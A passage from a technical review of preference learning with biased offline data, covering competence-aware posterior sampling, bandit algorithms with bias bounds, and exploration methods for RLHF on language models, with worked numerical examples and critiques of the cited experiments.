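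Five comparisons can plausibly help this much because answers share features. Each choice gives information about the weights, and so about answers the rater never saw. The dissertation reports the same range but lists 50 answers, six features and 300 rounds, so it is unclear which settings produced that range.

This rater was mediocre only in deliberateness. At λ = 100, the typical error in each weight is 0.01. In the running example, a rater with β = 5 and weights this accurate would choose A over B more than 99% of the time, though the simulated answers may have been closer in quality. The result shows the value of a few comparisons by a well-informed rater who sometimes hesitates.

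Another test varied the number of features and the similarity of the answers. Posterior sampling without offline data had a cumulative regret of 58–64, while warmPref-PS had 33–35. Most of this advantage could come from having offline data. The natural way to measure the value of modelling competence is to compare warmPref-PS with a learner that uses the same data but ignores competence. Agnihotri reports that a "naive" version of posterior sampling gained less than warmPref-PS as λ rose, which suggests that the competence model helps. He did not compare warmPref-PS with a learner that fits a reward model to the offline choices and converts them into scores, arguing that the conversion would make the comparison unfair. Developers commonly use such reward models, so this comparison would have been useful.

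Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on two standard simulated tasks. In RiverSwim, an agent has to keep swimming against a current to reach a large reward, while a small reward is easy to get. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 offline comparisons by a rater with β = 10 and λ = 50, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods, LPbRL and dueling posterior sampling.

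Of those comparisons, only the one with dueling posterior sampling was on equal terms, because both methods started from the same offline data. LPbRL received no offline data because its designers had not specified how to use it. PSPL also did better than DPO and a related method, both trained only offline. That result supports collecting online feedback, but it doesn't show that PSPL uses the feedback better than another online method would.

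### Images judged by a formula

The image experiment is closer to real use. For offline data, Agnihotri and colleagues used 50,000 human choices from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 choices between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. The image generator starts from random noise and removes it gradually in 50 steps, so they treated the whole sequence as a trajectory.

The features that described each trajectory were how well the final image matched the prompt, the amount of noise predicted at each step, and the step's position in the sequence. Every image took 50 steps, so the positions always added up to the same total and could not affect any comparison. The learned reward therefore depended only on the match with the prompt and the noise, which left little room to represent, for example, a rater's taste in colour or composition.

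In the online phase, an automatic formula rather than people chose between new images. It gave 70% of the weight to ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and 30% to a model that scores visual appeal. The researchers treated the formula as a perfect expert, with infinite β and λ. They used the same formula to evaluate the final images, averaging over ten attempts.

PSPL's sample images scored higher than those from dueling posterior sampling, with about 6% more training time (3.73 hours against 3.52). This is evidence that PSPL can use real offline choices and improve an image generator by a given standard. The scores came from the same formula that had guided the training, so they don't show that people would prefer the images. The online rater was perfect, so the experiment also couldn't test how PSPL performs with an incompetent one.

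### What happens when β and λ are wrong

In practice, λ has to be given to the learner because it cannot be inferred from one rater's choices. The researchers tested both algorithms with wrong values of λ, when the true value was 1,000, and separately with wrong values of β, when the true value was 10. Performance fell as the assumed value moved further from the true one, but both algorithms still did better than the other methods. They also did better than those methods when the simulated rater always chose the output with the higher estimated score, although both algorithms assume some randomness in the rater's choices.

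The tests of assuming the wrong λ cover the safer kind of mistake. At λ = 1,000 the typical error in each weight is 0.001, so the rater is almost always right. A learner that assumes a lower value ignores some good advice and has to learn more online, while one that assumes a higher value relies even more on advice that is already excellent.

A mistaken rater is dangerous when the learner treats the rater as an expert. Suppose warmPref-PS can produce only A and B, and has learned the mistaken rater's weights exactly from extensive offline data. B is 1 point better than A by those weights and 1.5 points worse by θ. The table assumes a broad starting distribution and score noise with variance 1. It gives the chance that the learner tries A in its first online round, and the number of average scores it would need for each answer before it estimated A to be better than B.

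| Assumed λ | Chance of trying A first | Scores needed for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 3 |
| 10 | Less than 1 in a billion | 67 |
| 100 | Practically zero | 6,667 |

At λ = 100, the value used in the main warmPref-PS experiments, the learner would produce B in all 100 online rounds. Online scores could in principle correct the error, but the learner would almost never collect a score for A. The algorithm therefore isn't robust to every wrong value of λ, and overestimating a rater is much more harmful than underestimating one.

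PSPL is less sensitive to λ, partly because of the form of its loss. For any given ϑ, the best estimate of θ under the loss lies between ϑ and the centre of the starting distribution. If that centre is zero and the distribution is equally broad for every weight, the estimate is a scaled-down copy of ϑ. With a starting variance of 1, it is half the size of ϑ at λ = 1 and 99% of its size at λ = 10. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which trajectory scores highest, so in that case the assumed λ mainly affects how much the random draws vary. Good results with a misstated λ therefore don't show that PSPL can detect and discount a mistaken rater.

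### What simulated raters leave out

The simulated raters had the kind of flaws the algorithms were built to handle. Each rater's weights came from a bell curve centred on θ, so the experiments never included a bias shared by a whole crowd. No value of λ describes such a bias properly. A low λ makes the learner trust the crowd less, even on features the crowd judges well.

The simulated raters and the learner also used the same list of features. If a real rater responds to something not on the list, such as a confident tone, the learner will attribute those choices to the listed features that tend to accompany it. Each simulated rater's β and weights stayed fixed, so the experiments did not test changes in competence either.

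A more informative test would use real raters on questions with answers that a program can check. The developer could collect offline choices from people who have no time to verify the answers, then give warmPref-PS online scores from the checker. Comparing warmPref-PS with a learner that trusts the choices completely and one that ignores them would show whether modelling competence helps when the raters' mistakes are real.

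## When online feedback can correct biased offline data

Whether online feedback can correct a mistaken rater's data depends mainly on who gives the feedback. If the same rater answers the new questions, the mistake remains no matter how many the learner asks. Feedback that reflects the true reward can correct the mistake, but the learner may have to give up a lot of reward to discover it.

### When the same rater answers

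PSPL puts its online questions to the rater who supplied the offline comparisons, so the most the answers can ever reveal is ϑ. Suppose the learner knows ϑ exactly. Its starting distribution for θ is normal with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and ϑ is normal around θ with variance 1/λ² in each weight. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of θ given ϑ is, apart from a constant,

−½(θ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(θ − μ₀) − (λ²/2)‖ϑ − θ‖²

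The terms that are quadratic in θ add up to −½θᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ + λ²I)θ. In a normal distribution the matrix in that position is the inverse of the covariance, so the covariance that remains is

(Σ₀⁻¹ + λ²I)⁻¹

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula. With a single weight and a starting variance of 1, the remaining variance is 1/(1 + λ²), which is 0.2 at λ = 2 and about 0.01 at λ = 10.

This uncertainty reduces the true reward the learner gets. Suppose the learner must choose between A and B, and its starting distribution gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The table shows how much true reward it loses on average, over all possible values of θ and ϑ, even if it knows ϑ perfectly and makes the best use of it.

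| Rater | Variance left in each weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.56 |
| λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| λ = 2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| λ = 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

These limits conflict with the main theorem about PSPL. Agnihotri and colleagues measure simple regret by θ, and their bound falls towards zero as online episodes accumulate, even if λ is low. The bound would eventually fall below the losses in the table, which no learner can avoid.

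The conflict would disappear if the rater formed a new estimate ϑ for every comparison, because the errors would then average out. Agnihotri and colleagues update the learner's distribution by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices given θ, which is valid only if ϑ is new each time or equal to θ. But they define ϑ as the rater's one estimate, and the practical version of PSPL fits a single ϑ to all the choices. Their main experiment could hardly have revealed the problem, because at λ = 50 the variance of a weight falls from 1 to only 0.0004.

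Adding raters can help even when asking the original rater new questions cannot. If M raters make independent errors, Mλ² replaces λ² in the formula, so 25 raters with λ = 2 reveal as much about θ as one rater with λ = 10. Errors shared by all the raters would remain.

### Two worlds with the same offline data

Now suppose the new feedback does reflect the true reward, as in warmPref-PS. A learner that keeps trying every option will eventually correct any error. Ideally, it would learn faster with offline data than without them when the data are good, and no slower when they are bad. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that no learner can do both without further information about the bias.

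The comparison baseline for the learners is UCB, a standard method that ignores offline data. UCB gives each option an upper confidence limit, the option's average score so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest limit.

To see why the ideal is impossible, suppose a company has plenty of scores from its existing users, who rate plain answers 0.1 higher than polished ones on average. It will now serve a new group of users for 100,000 rounds, and each of their scores has random noise with variance 1. In the first world, the new users have the same tastes as the old ones. In the second, they rate plain answers as before but rate polished answers 0.1 higher than plain ones. The argument then has five steps:

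1. The offline data are the same in both worlds, so even an unlimited amount cannot show which world the learner is in.
2. Plain answers receive the same scores in both worlds. Only online scores for polished answers can tell the worlds apart.
3. In the first world, each polished answer costs 0.1. A learner that benefits from the offline data there must produce few of them. Say it produces 25 on average and loses 2.5.
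4. The average score of a polished answer differs by 0.2 between the worlds. The KL divergence between what the learner sees in the two worlds is therefore 25 × 0.2²/2 = 0.5. By Pinsker's inequality, which turns a KL divergence into a limit on differences in probability, no event can be more than 50 percentage points likelier in one world than in the other.
5. In the first world, the learner is almost certain to produce plain answers in more than half of the rounds. In the second, it must therefore do so with a probability of nearly 50% or more. Each plain answer costs 0.1 there, so its expected loss is at least about 2,500.

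A learner that ignored the offline data could try each kind of answer 2,500 times and then keep the one with the higher average, losing about 250 in either world. The learner that trusted the data avoids almost all of that loss in the first world but loses at least ten times as much in the second.

Cheung and Lyu prove the general result in the same way, using gaps that shrink as the number of rounds T grows. If a learner's regret in the first world grows more slowly than UCB's by a factor of some power of T, its regret in the second world grows faster than √T.

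The result rules out a guarantee, but trusting the data can still be a good bet. A learner that never tried a polished answer would lose nothing in the first world and 10,000 in the second. Its expected loss is lower than the cautious learner's 250 if the first world is more than 97.5% likely. The developer needs some reason other than the offline scores to believe that.

### MIN-UCB and the bias bound

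Cheung and Lyu get around the impossibility by giving the learner one more piece of information, a bias bound V. This is a number known to be at least as large as the difference between an option's average offline reward and its true reward. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper limits for each option. If the option has n offline and m online samples, the limits are

online average + √(c/m)

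combined average + √(c/(m + n)) + V × n/(m + n)

where c = 2 log(2t/δ), t is the current round and δ is the accepted chance of error. The last term allows for the largest bias the offline samples could have added to the combined average. If V is valid, both limits are very likely to lie above the true reward, so the lower of the two is also safe to use. MIN-UCB takes the lower limit for each option and then picks the option whose limit is highest.

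Suppose an option has 1,000 offline and 50 online samples with equal averages, and c = 20. The online margin is √(20/50) = 0.63. At V = 0.05, the combined margin is 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19, so MIN-UCB uses the offline data. At V = 0.6, the combined margin is 0.14 + 0.57 = 0.71, so MIN-UCB uses only the online data. The two margins are equal when V is about 0.52.

The offline data matter less as online samples accumulate. The next table keeps c at 20, although in practice it grows slowly.

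| Online samples | Online margin | Combined margin, V = 0.05 | Combined margin, V = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.16 |

After 5,000 online samples, MIN-UCB ignores even the data with the small bias bound. More offline data would have limited benefit, because even an unlimited amount leaves the combined margin at V. Online samples alone reach that margin at 20/V² samples, which is 8,000 when V = 0.05 and 56 when V = 0.6.

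In simulations with four options, MIN-UCB did better than UCB when V was small and about as well when V was large. A version that always used the combined limit did badly when V was large. Cheung and Lyu also prove that no reliable learner given the same V can do much better than MIN-UCB.

All of this depends on V being large enough. Suppose the developer sets V to 0.05, but the offline data understate the best option's reward by 0.6. With 50 online samples, the combined limit is typically about 0.39 below that option's true reward. The online limit would be high enough, but MIN-UCB uses the lower of the two. The combined limit would typically reach the true reward again only after about 14,000 online samples of the option, which the learner may never collect because the option looks poor. Setting V too low is therefore much like assuming too high a λ in warmPref-PS.

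### Why the direction of the bias matters

Offline data save effort by showing that an option is worse than the best one, so the learner can stop trying it sooner. If the option's true reward is g below the best, Cheung and Lyu show that n offline samples do the work of about

n × (1 − ω/g)²

online samples, where ω is V plus the amount by which the offline data overstate the option. If ω is g or more, the offline samples save nothing.

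Suppose g = 0.5, V = 0.2 and n = 1,000. The offline samples can replace 360 online samples if they are accurate, 40 if they overstate the option's value by 0.2, and 1,000 if they understate it by 0.2. Data that understate a bad option's value are more useful than accurate data because they help the learner reject that option.

A mistaken rater tends to overrate the bad answers that matter most. Suppose the rater with weights (0.5, 1.5) had given scores instead of making comparisons. The wrong but polished answer B would score 1.5, although its true reward is 0.5. A valid V for B must then be at least 1, so ω is at least 2. B's true reward is only 2 below C's, so the offline scores for B don't reduce the number of online scores the learner needs to find out that B is worse.

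### Finding the best option

*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) adapts the idea to a learner that must name the best option with a chosen level of confidence, using as few online samples as possible. The impossibility result is stronger here. A learner that must be right 95% of the time in every possible world must be right that often in both of the worlds with plain and polished answers. If nothing limits the bias, it needs at least 130 online scores for polished answers on average to tell the two worlds apart this reliably, however many offline scores it has and even if they are accurate.

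Their algorithm, LUCB-H, therefore also needs a bias bound. For each option, it calculates upper and lower confidence limits with and without the offline data, then keeps the tighter upper limit and the tighter lower limit. In each round, it tries the two options with the highest upper limits. It stops when one option's lower limit is at least as high as the other's upper limit.

Yang and colleagues prove that offline data about a worse option help when ω is less than a quarter of the gap between that option's true reward and the best option's. In one set of simulations, the best of five options had a true reward of 0.8 and the others 0.4. LUCB-H needed far fewer online samples than the standard method when the offline data were "beneficial", and about as many when they were misleading. But the beneficial data were biased too, putting the best option at 0.9 and the others at 0.2, which exaggerated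 the gap. Accurate data would have had an ω of 0.2, given the V of 0.2 used for the worse options, and the theorem guarantees a benefit only when ω is below 0.1. The simulations therefore don't show how much LUCB-H gains from accurate data.

*Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2025) presents a related method for choosing sets of options. In simulations with three levels of bias, the method matched or beat purely online and purely offline learning.

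### Testing for bias first

A developer who has no bound on the bias could try to measure it before deciding whether to use the data. In *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025) calculate what this costs a seller who sets prices using customers' features and has sales records from another market.

They first assume a known V, which here is an upper bound on the distance between the two markets' demand parameters. If the records cover a wide enough range of prices and customers, regret over T rounds is roughly the smaller of √T and V²T, ignoring constants. V is squared because small pricing errors near the best price lose very little revenue. Over 10,000 rounds, a seller using only online feedback has a regret of about 100. The records reduce this to 25 at V = 0.05 but do not help once V reaches 0.1.

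When V is unknown, the seller first sets random prices for a short test period and estimates demand from the resulting sales. If this estimate is close to the one from the old records, the seller uses the old records for all remaining rounds. Otherwise, the seller ignores them and learns online. The table gives the approximate regret over 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants.

| Strategy | Regret with negligible bias | Regret with the worst bias |
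|---|---|---|
| Ignore the records | 100 | 100 |
| Test for 10 rounds | 10 | 1,000 |
| Test for 40 rounds | 40 | 250 |

The worst bias is one just small enough for the test to miss, because the seller then relies on misleading records until the end. A longer test detects smaller biases but costs more when the records are good. Testing lets the seller choose how much to risk, but, consistent with the impossibility result, every test that can beat the online seller does worse than that seller at some level of bias.

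### Bias that differs between features

When answers share features, a bias in one feature's weight affects every answer with that feature. If the learner has only a single bound V on the distance between the crowd's weights and the true weights θ, it cannot tell which features the crowd weighs accurately. Suppose the true weights on correctness and polish are (2, 0.5), but the crowd judges by (2, 3). The crowd weighs correctness accurately and overvalues polish by 2.5, so V must be at least 2.5. Even if V is exactly 2.5, the true weight on correctness could be anything from −0.5 to 4.5, so the learner cannot even be sure that correct answers are better than incorrect ones.

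Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, give each direction its own limit. Write b for the difference between the weights behind the offline data and θ. Their bound, with its scale built into a matrix M, is

bᵀMb ≤ 1

A large entry on the diagonal of M means that the weight on the corresponding feature can have little bias. If M has 100 for correctness and 0.16 for polish, and zeros elsewhere, the weight on correctness can be off by at most 0.1 and the weight on polish by at most 2.5. The data are then enough to establish that A is better than X, which is neither correct nor polished, but not whether A is better than B, because the true weight on polish could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5. The learner can therefore use its online trials to find out how much polish is worth.

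Han and colleagues prove that a single bound can be too coarse even if the learner knows the offline weights exactly. They construct three problems with the same offline data and the same valid bound. In one, a fixed action is always best, so a learner that always takes it loses no reward. The other two differ in the sign of a hidden bias, and every learner loses reward in at least one of those two.

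The Ellipsoidal-MINUCB algorithm also calculates limits with and without the offline data and uses the tighter ones. It gains most when the offline data are plentiful in the directions with little bias. If the developer has no bias bound M, a second version estimates one during learning by taking the difference between the offline and online estimates of the weights and adding both margins of error. This is safe, but the benefit may be small. With a single feature and the same online samples used for both limits, the combined margin is never smaller than the online margin, because the estimated bias bound already includes the online uncertainty.

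### From scores to comparisons

MIN-UCB, LUCB-H and the direction-aware algorithm all learn from numerical rewards, so applying the results above to preference data is an inference. Han and colleagues do mention work on biased offline data in duelling bandits, where the learner receives comparisons.

The inference from scores to comparisons is fairly safe for the impossibility result. The argument requires two possible worlds with the same offline data, and gathering the evidence that separates them must reduce reward. Both conditions can hold when the feedback is comparisons. A learner with two scores can also turn them into a comparison, so a problem that is hard with scores should be at least as hard with comparisons. Bose and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to derive lower bounds for learning from comparisons.

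Bias bounds are harder to transfer to comparisons, which reveal only gaps between rewards, so V would have to limit the error in a gap. At β = 1, the mistaken rater's choices imply that A's reward is 1 below B's, when it is really 1.5 above, so V would have to be at least 2.5. A rater who knows θ but has a β of 0.2 produces a gap of 0.3 instead of 1.5, so V would have to be at least 1.2 even though this rater isn't mistaken about quality. A developer would need to correct for β first. Otherwise, noise in the rater's choices would be counted as bias.

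The online comparisons would also have to reflect the true reward. If the mistaken rater supplied them as well, the online and offline data would agree, and even a V of zero would look correct.

### Where could λ or V come from?

Both λ and V describe how far the offline data can mislead, but λ describes it in probabilities. For a rater with knowledgeability λ, 95% of the errors in a single weight are smaller than about 2/λ, which is 0.2 at λ = 10. For an answer with one feature, a V of 0.05 corresponds roughly to λ = 39. The match is approximate because a normal distribution has no upper limit on errors. If the answers have 20 features and λ = 10, a developer would need a limit of about 0.3 to be 95% sure of covering all 20 errors.

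warmPref-PS, which uses λ, never discards a rater's estimate, but always counts it as at most λ² online scores. MIN-UCB, which uses V, stops using offline data once they no longer tighten its limit. A valid V also accounts for bias shared by all the raters, which λ does not. However, λ lets the learner make better use of data that are probably good but could occasionally be very bad.

Neither number can come from the offline choices alone. Cheung and Lyu, and Yang and colleagues, point to methods such as cross-validation, which checks estimates against held-out data. This can measure the bias only if some of the held-out data reflect the true reward.

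A bound on the bias in offline scores saves work only if the developer can measure the bias on some answers and apply the result to others. If unbiased scores have noise with variance 1, a developer needs about 1,500 of them to measure one answer's true reward to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A developer who collected that many for every answer would hardly need the offline scores.

Past projects are one possible source. Suppose a developer has used the same pool of raters on ten projects with two features each, and later learned the true weights from experts or outcomes. If the 20 errors were independent and centred on zero, they would give a fairly good estimate of λ. The developer could also set the limit for each weight to the largest of the 20 errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding that limit. But the raters may understand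 the subject of a new project less well, and then the old errors would make both λ and V look better than they are.

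## Online exploration in training language models

MIN-UCB and related algorithms need confidence limits for every option or every feature. A language model can produce too many answers to compute limits for each one, and nobody has a full list of the features that make an answer good. Researchers who work on exploration in language models therefore estimate uncertainty with methods that need less computation. They also usually replace human raters with a reward model. If the judge that supplied the online feedback also scores the final policy, a high score shows that the policy learned that judge's standard, but not that exploration corrected the judge's mistakes.

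### Asking about pairs where the reward model is unsure

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a tenfold reduction in the number of comparisons needed, compared with the two- to fivefold reductions they attribute to earlier work. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

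Their reward model represents its own uncertainty. Besides the usual score, it has 100 small add-ons that each produce a slightly different score. Each add-on combines a fixed random network with a network trained on the choices. Training brings the 100 scores together where data are plentiful, while the random networks keep them apart where data are scarce. The add-ons increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

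For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. Each add-on predicts the probability that one answer in a pair will beat the other, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair for which these predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

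The variance in the add-ons' predictions distinguishes a lack of data from a rater's indecision. If half the add-ons predict that A beats B 90% of the time and the other half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 50%, the variance is zero, even though the rater's next choice is a coin flip. But a mistaken rater's choices also make the predictions agree. Once that rater has wrongly preferred B to A often enough, every add-on predicts a win for B and the algorithm moves on to other pairs.

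### The nudge, and a thousandfold projection

Online training often improves a policy for a while and then ruins it. In the method Asghari and colleagues started from, each update changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to p − ½, where p is the estimated probability that the answer beats its partner. At p = 0.7, the better answer gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both pushes. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15.

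The nudge prevented the collapse, probably because it weakens the push against rejected answers. That push can shift probability to answers nobody has judged, as happens in DPO. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but produced worse policies.

Offline RLHF, with all comparisons drawn from the starting policy, needed more than 200,000 choices to match what the exploring algorithm achieved with 20,000. Two other baselines fell in between. One retrained from scratch after every 25,600 choices, and the other learned online but picked its pairs at random.

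Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with a million online choices doing the work of a billion offline ones. They fitted this formula to each method's win rate after n choices, with its own values of a and b:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The tenfold saving at 20,000 choices is well supported, but the thousandfold saving at a million is speculative. For the saving to grow that much, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm as for the offline one. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used, and it assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, so a plateau in either would change the answer.

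A reward model replaced human raters in these comparisons. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, and it both made every choice during training and calculated the final win rates. It amounts to a rater with β = 1 whose weights are correct by definition. If it had learned to overvalue polish from the people whose choices it was trained on, the exploring algorithm would have learned to produce polish sooner and scored better as a result.

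Asghari and colleagues reply in part that their judge is much larger than Gemma, so its standard may be as hard to learn as a person's. That is a reason to expect similar savings with real raters, but it doesn't address the raters' mistakes. They also show an arithmetic problem that the offline model got wrong and the exploring model got right, but one example they chose is weak evidence that accuracy improved overall.

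### When optimism asks the wrong questions

Many other methods explore by optimism. They fit a reward to the raters' choices, adding a bonus for rewards under which some policy would do very well, and then train the policy on the fitted reward.

The bonus has to measure "very well" relative to a baseline, because otherwise a learner could raise the bonus by adding the same number to every score, which would leave the policy unchanged. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this version of the bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty. Practical methods avoid the problem in various ways, for example by measuring rewards relative to a fixed comparison policy.

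A fixed comparison policy creates a different problem, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* illustrates with three answers. One has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The comparison policy always gives the good answer, and the starting policy gives all three equally often. With probability 4/9, the first pair consists of the two bad answers. Neither has then been compared with the good answer, so both might be far better than it, and the optimistic policy produces them almost all the time. The rater keeps comparing one bad answer with the other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

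The paper proves that there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for exp(κR)/2 rounds, where R is the highest possible reward. That is about 11,000 rounds at κR = 10 and 243 million at κR = 20.

The remedy of drawing one answer in each pair from the fixed policy fails when that policy is poor. Suppose it nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and the learner has to choose between answers worth 10 and 8. Against the poor answer, the answer worth 10 would lose about 0.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and the answer worth 8 would lose about 3, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

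The paper's own algorithm pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the current policy, so the standard of comparison improves during training. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^((κ+1)/(2κ+1)), which is T^(2/3) at κ = 1 and approaches √T as κ increases. The bound no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards, but it grows with the square of the number of possible answers, and the proof gives each answer its own score. For a language model, the result is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to pair than for predicting how many comparisons training will need.

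### Bonuses for rare answers

Li and colleagues propose a bonus that pushes the policy away from answers it already gives often. One version subtracts the policy's probability of each answer, averaged over answers from the starting policy. Common answers dominate that average, so the bonus pushes hardest against them. In practice, Li and colleagues apply it only to rejected answers, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones.

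In experiments with Llama-3-8B, a reward model judged the answers during training, and GPT-4 judged them on a separate test, AlpacaEval 2. Under the KL penalty, three versions of the exploration bonus scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 on that test, compared with 25.7 for repeated DPO. Because the test used a different judge, the best result isn't just from fitting the reward model used in training. But the gains are inconsistent, since one version scored below repeated DPO.

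The results in mathematics are clearer. Li and colleagues removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 that it rarely answered correctly. On three tests, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts averaged about 62% with the bonus and 57% with DPO. Training and testing used the same standard, but that does little harm here because the standard is whether the answer is correct. The experiment shows that exploration can find good answers that the policy seldom gives. It doesn't show whether exploration can correct for raters' mistakes, because a program checked the answers.

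### Bonuses for missing data

An answer can remain rare under the starting policy after raters have judged it a thousand times, so rarity is a crude sign of uncertainty. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead base the bonus on past comparisons. Their method, DEPO, describes each answer by 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. If two answers differ by u, the uncertainty about the pair is

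√(uᵀV⁻¹u)

where V starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and gains uuᵀ with each comparison. Suppose V starts as the identity in the running example, and raters compare A with B 100 times. The uncertainty about A and B falls from 1.41 to 0.10. For A and C, which differ only in polish, it falls only from 1 to 0.71. Ten comparisons of A with C would bring it down to 0.29.

This calculation is sensible, but its effect on training looks small. DEPO adds the scaled uncertainty to the input of a logistic function that pushes up the probability of answers sampled earlier. With the default setting, this adds about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the strength of the push by at most about 2%. The added amount is larger for pairs with unusually high uncertainty.

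Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds and compared DEPO with DPO and two methods that use other exploration bonuses, XPO and POPO. The table shows the win rate according to the reward model that supplied the training choices, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. It also shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

| Method | Win rate, training judge | AlpacaEval 2 | GPQA |
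|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.2 | 32.4 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 | 31.2 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 | 31.0 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 | 31.9 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 | 32.5 |

DEPO scored highest with both judges, though its lead over POPO is small. The AlpacaEval scores suggest that the policies learned more than the quirks of one reward model. But the AlpacaEval score roughly quadrupled while accuracy on GPQA barely moved, so two AI judges can both rate answers as much better without any real gain in knowledge of science. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 71.8% to 78.4%, but DPO reached 77.4% without a bonus.

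Zhang and colleagues also tested DEPO on programming, where the program that passed more test cases won each comparison. On new problems of medium difficulty, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with DPO and to 18.8% with DEPO. As in the mathematics experiment, this is evidence that DEPO speeds up learning from a reliable judge.

Another test supports the warning about poor fixed policies. The average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both answers came from the current policy, but −2.63 when one came from the starting policy and the other from the previous round's policy.

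### Letting flawed reward models suggest answers

Developers often have reward models that are roughly right, such as one built for another language or a formula that measures overlap with a reference summary. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to decide which answers a better judge should see.

Their approach depends on a link between a policy's quality and its coverage. Let π* be the best policy under the KL penalty. They measure how well another policy π covers it by averaging π*(y)/π(y) over answers from π*, so 1 is perfect and larger values are worse. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then

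coverage ≤ 1 + K × κ × (value of π* − value of π)

Here a policy's value is its average true reward minus the KL penalty, and K = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − ln x) with x = exp(2κR). This limit on a policy's coverage coefficient falls as the policy's value approaches the best value.

The next table applies the definitions to the running example at κ = 1, with a starting policy that gives A, B and C equally often. The trained policies use the scores that each rater's choices would reveal with unlimited data.

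| Policy | Value lost against π* | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a rater who knows θ, β = 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Starting policy | 0.29 | 1.37 |
| Trained on the mistaken rater, β = 1 | 0.33 | 1.62 |

The KL penalty is essential here because it makes the best policy spread its probability over several answers, so a policy that almost never gave one of those likely answers would lose value. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the second-best answer might lose almost no value and still never produce the best one.

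However, the limit is loose. For the starting policy in the table, it is about 45, while the true figure is 1.37, and K grows roughly as exp(2κR). The limit also doesn't guarantee that the better of any two policies has the better coverage.

Huang and colleagues trained T5-small, a model with only 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles. The flawed judges were two formulas that compare a summary with a human-written one, and two larger T5 models. For each article, the policy wrote 32 summaries, and one flawed judge picked the four it rated highest. A reward model based on Llama 3 stood in for human raters and scored these four and four ordinary summaries. The highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a training pair. The algorithm chose among the flawed judges by how often their picks won, and could also use none of them.

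After three rounds, the policy beat one trained without suggestions in 54.0% of comparisons. It beat a policy that always used the worst flawed judge in 53.3%, and roughly matched one that always used the best (50.6%). By the third round, the algorithm had largely stopped using suggestions, because the policy had caught up with the flawed judges.

The same reward model chose the training pairs and scored the final policies, so the experiment can't reveal that model's own mistakes. But it does show a safer way to use flawed judges. They supplied no labels, so their mistakes affected only which answers the better judge saw. The mistaken rater in the running example could help in the same way, by suggesting both C and the lavish answer. A judge who knows θ would then choose C.

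### Weak labels and a better judge

None of these exploration experiments starts with comparisons from weak raters and then collects online feedback from a better judge. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the online feedback comes from a reward model trained on the offline comparisons, so it can reproduce errors in those comparisons.

Better judges are available. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that labels from AI models alone had agreement rates of 75% on objective comparisons and 63% on subjective ones. People working without AI tools reached 81% and 76%, and combining people, AI models and retrieved examples raised the rates to 93% and 84%.

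*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the missing experiment by correcting weak labels with better ones. The method trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for every pair, then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. It reverses the labels that conflict most with the scores and sends the next most doubtful ones to a person. It then retrains the reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that the scores support most strongly. It repeats this cycle several times.

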